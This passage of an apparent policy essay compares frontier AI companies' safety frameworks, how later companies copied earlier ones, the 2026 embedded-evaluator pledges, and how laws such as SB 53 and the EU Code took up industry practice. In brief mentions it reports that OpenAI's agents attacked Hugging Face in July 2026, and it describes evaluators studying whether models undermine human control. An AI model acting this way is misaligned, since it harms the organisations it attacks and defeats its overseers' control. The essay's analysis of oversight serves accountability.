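Broadly the same companies are near the top and bottom of both columns. But six companies have all nine elements, and their scores range from 18% to 34%, so one company can promise nearly twice as much as another with the same elements. Companies that published early didn't always promise more. Google DeepMind, one of the first three, scored slightly below Meta and much closer to the later seven than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

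Frameworks with the same total score can also differ. xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16% overall, but xAI scored 22% on identifying risks and only 5% on treating them, while NVIDIA scored 14% on each and did better on governance.

SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, compared with 34% for the highest-scoring company. The 20-point gap exists partly because companies do well at different things. Amazon, which runs a large cloud business, scored highest for security measures and described them over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards. G42 was the only company with a formal management committee for risk. NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, partly because it promises regular safety drills. Part of the gap is probably noise, because picking the highest of twelve rough scores 65 times favours scores that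 happened to come out too high.

The frameworks are also alike in what they leave out. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet, or for setting a numerical standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The lack of numerical standards may only reflect immature science, since nobody knows how to set a good one. Letting evaluators publish freely needs no new science, so that omission is harder to explain that way.

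### Same heading, different promise

METR found a condition for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but conditions that count equally toward that total can commit companies to different things. OpenAI's is fairly definite. The company will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, but doesn't tie the promise to a particular level. Meta's promise to stop, in its 2025 framework, applied only to a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that gave attackers something they could already get elsewhere might not have qualified. The passage METR quotes from NVIDIA mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", with no account of who decides or what would make a pause necessary.

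Small differences in wording can also change a commitment. Google DeepMind lists conditions under which it would find a model's risk acceptable, but introduces them with "for example", so it could accept a model on other grounds. Zhu, who graded commitments on a scale from "must" down to "may", distinguished "for example" from "including". Under that rule, a company that promises tests "including" cyberattack and biology has to run at least those two, while one that promises tests, "for example" on cyberattack and biology, could run others instead.

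Evaluation timetables show the gap between the two measures. METR found a timetable in nine of the twelve frameworks, but SaferAI gave seven of them 10% or less for how often they would test. At least four companies must therefore have a timetable by METR's measure and almost none by SaferAI's. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver, near the bottom of the overall ranking, aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Amazon promised to evaluate "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before release, which gives some idea of when it would test but not how often.

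The main weakness of SaferAI's scores is that they reward a company for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good. A company could set a capability threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it and still score well for having a threshold. SaferAI also graded only the frameworks, not whether companies followed them, so a company with strict internal practices would do badly if its framework were vague. AI Lab Watch, which grades the companies' safety work more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind.

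Some of the scoring is debatable. On halting, SaferAI gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI 50% each, and everyone else 25% or less. Yet xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in certain circumstances, which sounds weaker than Microsoft's "we will pause". Microsoft may have scored lower because it didn't specify what would trigger the pause. A reader who gave more weight to how firm the commitment is could reasonably rank Microsoft above xAI.

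SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as it disclosed, and then ranked it third. Even without favouritism, a company that took SaferAI's advice would naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria. Removing G42 leaves the median at 18%, but the 54% would fall, because G42 holds some of the highest individual scores.

Any such comparison also depends on which versions are compared. Zhu's collection contains 43 framework texts from the twelve developers, and most of the changes Zhu traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment. In nine cases, a company changed the text but kept the same web address or version label, without marking it as a new version. Two people who downloaded what looked like the same framework a few months apart could therefore have had texts with different commitments.

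## Did later companies copy the first three?

Microsoft almost certainly borrowed from OpenAI. Amazon's framework resembles Google DeepMind's much more loosely, and those of Cohere, NVIDIA, Meta, Magic and xAI each depart from the first three in some important way. Imitation therefore explains part of the wording but not the whole pattern. Sociologists also distinguish between kinds of imitation, which leave different evidence.

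### Three ways to copy

Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, distinguished three kinds of imitation. Organisations may copy whatever is common (frequency imitation), copy organisations with certain features, such as success (trait imitation), or copy a practice that seems to have worked for others (outcome imitation). They examined which investment bank each buyer hired as its adviser in 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. All three kinds occurred, each independently of the others, but buyers learned from other companies' results only when those results were very conspicuous. Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation and affected the other two less consistently.

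Later companies had little basis for outcome imitation, because by early 2025 nobody had evidence that a framework had prevented a disaster. At most, they could see that publishing one had been good for Anthropic's reputation.

Frequency and trait imitation are harder to tell apart. In August 2024 only three companies had published a framework, and all three used capability thresholds, so a newcomer that adopted thresholds could have been following the common practice or following Anthropic. Features that only one of the first three had are more useful, because they show which company the newcomer was looking at.

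### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 had a feature of this kind. OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas, where "low" meant that the risk was not yet a significant problem and "critical" meant the greatest concern. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), published fourteen months later, has the same four levels. This is how the two companies defined them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

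| Level | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is about as useful as existing resources, such as the internet | The model doesn't answer questions about such attacks, or gives only public information |
| Medium | It gives existing experts better help with a known threat | It gives an existing expert some help with a known threat |
| High | An expert can develop a new threat, or someone with basic training in the field can create a threat | It gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone with moderate skills with a known one |
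| Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone can create a known one, or the model can do all the work itself when connected to equipment | It gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for someone with low skills |

Any company might have chosen those four words. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for rating software flaws, also uses them, and Microsoft's security staff would have known it well. The definitions are much stronger evidence of copying. At the high level, both companies pair an expert making a new threat with a less skilled person making a known one. At the critical level, both make the new threat more dangerous and lower the skill needed for the known one. Anthropic divided the problem differently, with two weapons thresholds that, as METR quotes them, separate help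 for people with a basic technical background from help for state weapons programmes.

The two companies also use the levels in the same way. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI planned to score each risk before and after adding safeguards, and to release only models that scored medium or below. Microsoft gives each model a "pre-mitigation" score, adds safeguards if the score is high or critical, and then tests again to check that the score has fallen to low or medium. OpenAI used the term "Tracked Risk Categories", and Microsoft used "tracked capabilities". Microsoft covers three of OpenAI's four areas (weapons, cyberattack and autonomy) and omits persuasion.

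Microsoft didn't copy everything. It left out OpenAI's third route to the critical level, in which the model makes the weapon without human help. It also added a screening stage, which runs general benchmarks on its most advanced models in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Only models that do unusually well get the full tests for dangerous abilities. Microsoft has a practical reason to screen first, because it develops and uses a wide range of models, many of them built for speed rather than advanced abilities.

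In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the lower half of its scale, keeping only the High and Critical thresholds (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Microsoft revised its own framework in February 2026 but left the definitions of all four weapons levels unchanged. Microsoft therefore seems to have borrowed the scale once, when it needed wording for its own framework, and then stopped following OpenAI. It may also have kept the lower levels because its rule for releasing models depends on the word "medium".

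The revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) suggests that Microsoft was by then drawing on sources other than the first three companies. It added harmful manipulation and loss of control to the abilities Microsoft tracks, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion the year before. The change log links the update to the EU Code and to new laws in New York and California. The framework also cites the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a survey of the thresholds that developers commonly use.

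One change in Microsoft's 2026 text looks like frequency imitation, which means copying a practice because many others have adopted it. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat its full tests at least every six months. It now repeats them only when something has materially changed a model's risk, and in the change log it attributes this to alignment with "emerging industry standards".

### What shared wording can prove

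Shared wording of this kind is good evidence that one text derives from another, or that both derive from a third, but it is poor evidence of the companies' motives.

If Microsoft followed OpenAI because OpenAI had prestige, that would be trait imitation. But the companies were also partners. In its response to the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, through which the two reviewed frontier models before release. People who assess the same models together would find it convenient to use the same scale, whatever they think of each other's reputation. Or Microsoft's staff may have compared the published frameworks and decided that OpenAI's weapons levels were the best. Any of these motives could have produced the same table.

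Microsoft's acknowledgements don't show whether it copied earlier frameworks. The company writes that its framework "has its genesis" in the Seoul commitments. It thanks internal and external experts for advice on which risks to track, and refers to the Frontier Model Forum's work on security and safeguards, but it doesn't mention OpenAI or METR. The omission is only weak evidence that Microsoft didn't draw on their work, since corporate policies seldom name their sources, and a company might well prefer to credit a promise it made alongside governments rather than another developer's document.

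It is harder to tell whether the other companies drew directly on the first three frameworks, because METR had published a summary of them, with excerpts, several months before the rush of new frameworks in February 2025. A company could have followed the usual outline without reading any of the three originals.

Magic could have drawn on any of several documents. Its four threat models are cyberattack, automated AI research, autonomous replication and biological weapons, the same four that METR listed in its summary. Magic calls the third "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", a term that METR's researchers used in 2023. METR also advises companies on frameworks, so Magic may have picked up the wording in conversation.

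The link between Amazon's framework and Google DeepMind's is little more than a similar phrase. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. It was using the term in May 2024, nine months before Amazon published its framework. Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", which mark abilities that could cause severe risks to public safety. Under both frameworks, a model that reaches one of these levels or thresholds needs stronger safeguards.

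Google DeepMind and Amazon define their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind starts from the main ways a model could cause severe harm and works back to the minimum abilities it would need, whereas Amazon refers only to abilities within certain areas of risk. Amazon's phrase "Critical Capability Thresholds" could also be a blend of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" and "capability thresholds", a term Google DeepMind uses to describe those levels and Anthropic uses as well. Two companies might easily choose such ordinary words independently. The phrase makes some borrowing likely, but it is much weaker evidence than Microsoft's paired definitions.

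### The companies that went their own way

Cohere is the hardest case to explain by imitation. It gave a reason for leaving out self-replicating AI, so it knew about at least one of the risks that leading companies were writing about and chose not to follow them. A company copying for the sake of appearances would probably have started with the famous risks rather than the everyday business harms that Cohere covered.

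NVIDIA may have copied a method from outside AI. Its formula of likelihood times severity times observability closely resembles failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers have long used to find weak points in products. They multiply how severe a fault would be, how often it would occur and how hard it would be to detect. NVIDIA also bases a model's risk category on its intended use and degree of autonomy, as well as its abilities. Engineers at a hardware company might naturally use a method they already knew. That would still be copying, but it would make NVIDIA's framework less like those of other AI companies.

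In its 2025 framework, Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. It then lists threat scenarios that could lead to that outcome and assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out. Its critical threshold covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. Meta may have set the threshold there because it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

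Even so, Meta's levels are moderate, high and critical, which is very close to OpenAI's vocabulary. The labels could have come from OpenAI even though the method didn't. By May 2025, industry guidance included Meta's outcome-based approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) called capability thresholds the most common type in biosafety, but also presented outcome-based thresholds as a way of linking models to eventual harms. So the later companies sometimes introduced approaches that others could copy.

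Magic and xAI rely on benchmark scores more heavily than most of the other companies, according to METR. xAI set its limit as a percentage of restricted questions answered. Magic described its dangerous capability levels as "illustrative" and promised to develop detailed tests before releasing advanced coding models. A public benchmark gives a small company an early warning, so it can wait to build expensive tests until it needs them. Microsoft also uses benchmarks in its screening stage, so the difference is one of degree.

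Most of these departures suit the company that made them, which counts against imitation as a general explanation. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell found that hospitals adopting late tended to take the standard version, but the late adopters of frameworks vary more than the pioneers, as the counts of common elements also show. This may be because the Seoul commitments required a framework but let companies decide much of its content. Some of the variation may reflect haste or indifference rather than careful tailoring, and readers can't tell from the documents alone whether a company thought hard and disagreed or stopped early.

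### Matching a pledge in September 2026

It is clearer who followed whom in a more recent case. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outside testers who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

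The idea of embedded evaluators spread quickly. The open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September, welcomed calls for them and linked to posts by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. More than a hundred people signed the letter, which asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Later that month, six companies signed a White House document that left out employee-like access and made a looser promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

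Anthropic acted first. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. "Employee-like" is Anthropic's own description, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the companies still set the terms.

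OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 22 September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gave it time to fix problems before the findings came out, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to study whether models try to undermine human control.
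- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI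 acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Under Apollo's agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed from a report but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may explain publicly what limits it worked under. Even with these protections, the critics seem right that this isn't the access an employee has. Within two months, two companies that had made the same promise were offering noticeably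 different arrangements.

OpenAI's motive is less clear than the copying. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so it needed to restore trust whatever Anthropic did. In November the company linked its programme to the White House document, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's pledge. But Altman had made the pledge before the companies signed the document, so signing it can't have prompted the pledge. Like Microsoft in 2025, OpenAI credited a commitment made with governments and left out the company whose example it had followed.

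## Did governments push companies toward one form, or did laws copy the companies?

Governments set the deadline that brought out most of the later frameworks, and since 2025 new laws have changed what the largest companies write. But the frameworks' basic plan is older than any of these demands, and the laws that passed mostly turned it into a legal duty. Microsoft and OpenAI both credited governments for steps that seem to owe at least as much to a rival company.

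### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments run to eight numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The core is a promise by each company to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
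- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights
- follow a written process if a model crosses a threshold, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all

Signatories also promised to assign responsibility internally, keep improving their methods, and tell the public how they were carrying out their other commitments.

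These commitments call for eight of the nine elements METR looks for in a framework, in some form. The exception is full elicitation, which is also the rarest element. METR found it in seven of the twelve frameworks. This fits the idea that companies wrote their frameworks to match the commitments, but only barely. The commitments do call for a condition for halting development, and only eight frameworks have one.

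The specification was loose enough that a company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. NVIDIA's risk formula and Meta's catastrophic outcomes both met it. The text also contains nothing about biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, so the commitments can't explain why nearly every Western company covers the first two. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, used the occasion to praise the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, and Cohere's framework nine months later had much the same priorities.

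Governments also did not invent the parts they did ask for. The first three companies had all published their frameworks before the summit opened. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's Anna Makanju called them a step toward "broader implementation of safety practices" like the framework her company had adopted the year before. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and finds it likely that governments negotiated the text with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. This evidence suggests that the British and South Korean governments persuaded thirteen more companies to promise what three were already doing.

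### A deadline without a penalty

The deadline had a clear effect. Five of the later seven companies published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. If each of the seven had decided independently and been equally likely to publish in any of the ten months from June 2024 to March 2025, the chance of five or more publishing in February would have been about 1 in 5,700. Companies watch one another, so their decisions were not really independent, and imitation can also produce a cluster. But imitation alone wouldn't explain why the cluster fell in the month governments had named.

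By then, governments had partly lost interest. The summits had begun as a venue where leading companies could present and improve their safety frameworks, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and shifted the emphasis away from safety. Even so, companies did not let the deadline pass, though they could have done so quietly. The British government was still adding signatories to its list on 7 February, days before the summit opened (UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)).

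Companies that missed the deadline faced few consequences. The commitments are voluntary and contain no sanctions, and no government has publicly punished a signatory for breaking them. In the 2024 press release, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Inflection still had no framework in METR's December 2025 index, though this may be because most of its staff had moved to Microsoft before the Seoul summit. For Mistral, the clearest public consequence has been a failing grade from a campaign group.

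The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already seen how governments treated broken promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that three of the four had not done so by April 2024. The responsible department told the magazine that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked when commitments would become mandatory.

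This was weak coercion. DiMaggio and Powell used the term for pressure from organisations that others depend on, and in early 2025 no developer's business depended on whether it had a safety framework. Companies may have been anticipating future laws. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the Seoul press release that the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all had a great deal at stake in future regulation and published frameworks, but IBM, which also had much at stake, published only a summary of its existing practices.

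### From promise to law

The EU legislated first. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act is vague about how to do this, and the details come from the EU Code, which outside experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must still comply and find another way to show it.

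The Code's safety chapter follows the structure of the frameworks and is stricter in places. METR quotes the measure on thresholds, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Signatories must also use outside evaluators, though CSIS notes two exceptions, for a model similar to one already considered safe and for a company that can't find adequate experts.

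Most of the large developers accepted this. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, shows that Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Magic and NVIDIA were not on the list. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Mistral's signature contrasts with its behaviour after Seoul, where it made a similar promise with no law behind it and didn't keep it.

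California followed with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four main duties for developers: publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new frontier model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The full duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also comply with their own frameworks, so breaking a promise in one can now be illegal.

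California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, under rules that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company at the $500 million revenue floor, the California maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the European maximum would be roughly fifteen times as large.

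It is unclear how many companies California's law covers. Brookings estimated five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also claimed that no existing model met the computing threshold. CSIS used public estimates from the research group Epoch AI and found three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. By that count the law would not cover Anthropic, yet Anthropic wrote a compliance document. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a company used, so Anthropic may know that it is over the threshold, or it may be choosing to comply voluntarily.

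New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. In its final form, it uses California's size criteria and requires companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but not to use them. Illinois legislators had recently approved SB 315 when CSIS finished its comparison in mid-2026. That bill requires outside evaluation and also places duties on the evaluators.

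### What the laws changed in the texts

On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's rules took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to say how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It set out its plan in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it has since updated. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

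OpenAI made the same split five months later. Its Frontier Governance Framework serves as the company's official framework in California and as the public summary of the framework the EU Code requires. OpenAI also kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the regulators changed.

OpenAI's compliance document repeats the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons almost word for word, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. It renames High to Tier 2 and Critical to Tier 3, in line with the Code's term "systemic risk tiers", and adds a Tier 1 below them for models that give little help.

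The definitions of harm did change. OpenAI now defines a severe harm as one that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which are California's figures. Its description of loss of control includes acts by an AI model that would amount to "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human committed them. That list comes from SB 53, and someone designing tests for an AI model would be unlikely to arrive at the same four crimes in the same order. xAI (2025) quotes the same passage of the law in its December 2025 framework.

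xAI's rewrite shows how little a company could change and still claim to comply. It renamed its Risk Management Framework the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, declared that the document complied with California's law, and quoted the legal definition of catastrophic risk. The sentence on scope is otherwise nearly the same as before, including the statement that it covers the thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". Its limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions is also unchanged.

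Google DeepMind didn't write a second document. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the framework's April 2026 text, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't needed one either. But the wording of Google DeepMind's single framework moved closer to that of the AI Act. In a submission to the OECD about version 2.0, Google described risks from "powerful capabilities of foundation models". Version 3.1 refers to "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term for what makes a general-purpose model a systemic risk.

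The choice of risks is a better test, because the European and American rules differ on it. CSIS found that the Code, SB 53 and the final version of RAISE all cover loss of control. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as using AI to sway an election, but none of the American state bills do. If the laws drove the changes, companies in general should have added loss of control, but only those that had accepted the Code should have added manipulation.

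| Company | EU Code's safety chapter | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Separate document for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Not listed | Added, December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | Added as "exploratory", May 2026 | Added, May 2026 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Added, September 2025 | Covered in part since February 2025 | No |
| Microsoft | Signed | Added, February 2026 | Added, February 2026 | No |
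| xAI | Signed | Not listed | Covered before the laws | No |
| Meta | Refused | Not listed | Added, April 2026 | No |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's entries refer to their compliance documents. The pattern mostly fits. All six companies now cover loss of control in some form, and the three that added manipulation had all signed the Code. Google DeepMind added manipulation about two months after the Code came out, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that these were its first capability levels for that risk. Meta, which refused to sign, added loss of control but not manipulation (Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*).

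Six companies are a small sample, and two of the five signatories didn't list manipulation. Tracking manipulation wasn't new in 2025, since OpenAI had tracked persuasion in its first framework and then dropped it. Companies may also have added loss of control because their models were becoming better at acting alone. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face couldn't have prompted these changes, because it came later, in July 2026.

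OpenAI seems to have addressed manipulation more in response to the law than because it changed its mind. Its compliance document has a table of tiers for the other three risks, but for harmful manipulation OpenAI wrote a short note explaining that the area needs more research and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may well be right about that, but it now covers the subject only in the document it wrote for regulators.

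Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is similar. The company dropped them from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but its Frontier Compliance Framework from two months earlier includes "cyber offense", which California's law also covers, in its tiered system for evaluating models. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree about cyberattacks more in their voluntary policies than in their legal documents.

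A comparison with companies outside the law's reach would help, but the evidence is poor. Cohere and Magic, which probably fall below California's revenue floor, had not revised their frameworks by December 2025, but neither had Amazon and NVIDIA, which are far above it, and California's rules had not yet taken effect. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It judged that these documents had "weak teeth", with some lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides.

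All the changes in the table date from before the Commission could fine anyone, and Anthropic and xAI published before California could. As of October 2026, no fine against a frontier developer under either regime seems to be public. Companies were therefore responding to the prospect of enforcement before they had seen how strict it would be. That might change quickly. Under SB 53, a company's framework can be used as evidence against the company, so a first penalty would give every developer a reason to promise less.

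A company has less to fear from breaking or withdrawing its more ambitious promises if it keeps them in a voluntary policy, outside the framework it files under the law. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives this as a reason for having two documents. Both have a legitimate reason to do so, since a voluntary policy can cover risks that lawmakers haven't defined and can change as the science does. Anthropic praised SB 53 because it would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Two months later, it openly withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. That promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which by then was no longer the document it used to comply with the law.

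### When the law follows the firms

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, described how the organisations that a law regulates can end up defining what it requires. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning comes from inside the field it governs.

Edelman's main example was American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. To show good faith, employers set up equal-opportunity offices and internal grievance procedures, often on the advice of personnel managers who presented these as protection against lawsuits. Other employers did the same until a responsible company was expected to have them. In a 1999 study, Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger showed that judges at first gave grievance procedures little weight but gradually came to accept them as evidence of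 compliance, so the advice became true because enough employers had followed it. Edelman worried that courts would give employers credit for having a procedure without asking whether it protected anyone.

This theory extends Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremony by explaining how outsiders, including judges, can take their idea of what is proper from the organisations themselves.

The EU's route is close to her sequence. A broad law came first, and the Code then supplied the details, many of which companies were already putting in their frameworks. California's route was more direct. Companies wrote their frameworks first and legislators then required them, so there was no vague law for companies to interpret. The California law leaves most of the content to the company. METR quotes the clause on thresholds, which requires a large developer to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier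 developer" but doesn't set a minimum.

Companies said much the same at the time. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, the company wrote that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic had reason to say this, since it had an interest in showing that the bill was reasonable and that its own policy was a model for others. It had also published a proposal for federal legislation earlier in 2025. The proposal had five main points:

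- a public framework for managing severe risks
- a public summary of tests when a model is released
- protection for whistleblowers
- flexible standards that don't lock in particular technical methods
- limits on scope, so that only the largest developers have to comply

All five have a close counterpart in SB 53, so Anthropic, which is subject to the law, had asked for nearly all of what it requires. That doesn't prove that legislators copied Anthropic, because the governor's expert group, which reported in June 2025, had also recommended transparency.

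### What passed and what didn't

CSIS provides the best test of legal endogeneity because it examines bills that failed as well as laws that passed. It covers nine instruments: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. All nine call for a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

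California's SB 1047 was the most demanding of the state bills. It would have put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, as well as on developers, who would have needed a way to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition, including lobbying by Meta, which argued that the bill's safety requirements were too broad and could hinder innovation (Future of Life Institute, *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations*, 2025). None of the later state bills that CSIS examined has a shutdown requirement.

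Provisions that went beyond industry practice continued to disappear after that. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but had lost it by the final text. RAISE began with the same requirement and a ban on releasing models whose risk was too high, but New York dropped both. Meta had opposed RAISE through trade groups.

Dropping the ban matters because the Seoul signatories had already promised something similar. American legislators therefore required companies to publish frameworks but left out the most demanding promise companies had made in them.

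When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. But he later signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and adds a revenue floor that excludes small companies however dangerous their models are. If his stated objection had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. A false sense of security arguably does less harm when the duties are light, but the clearest differences between the two bills are that SB 53 requires much less and that leading companies could accept it.

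After SB 53 passed, other legislators copied it, which looks like mimetic pressure among governments. CSIS calls the copying a possible "lock-in effect". RAISE and a pending bill in Massachusetts moved quickly to California's size criteria and its lower threshold of 50 deaths, and both chose disclosure over mandatory evaluation. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft federal bill used the same main elements and proposed to block state laws on AI development for three years. That month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) recommended a national framework built on the "emerging consensus" in state laws.

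Companies have tried to satisfy regulators in different jurisdictions with a single document. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a parallel set of rules such as the EU Code. Its Frontier Governance Framework serves both California and the EU.

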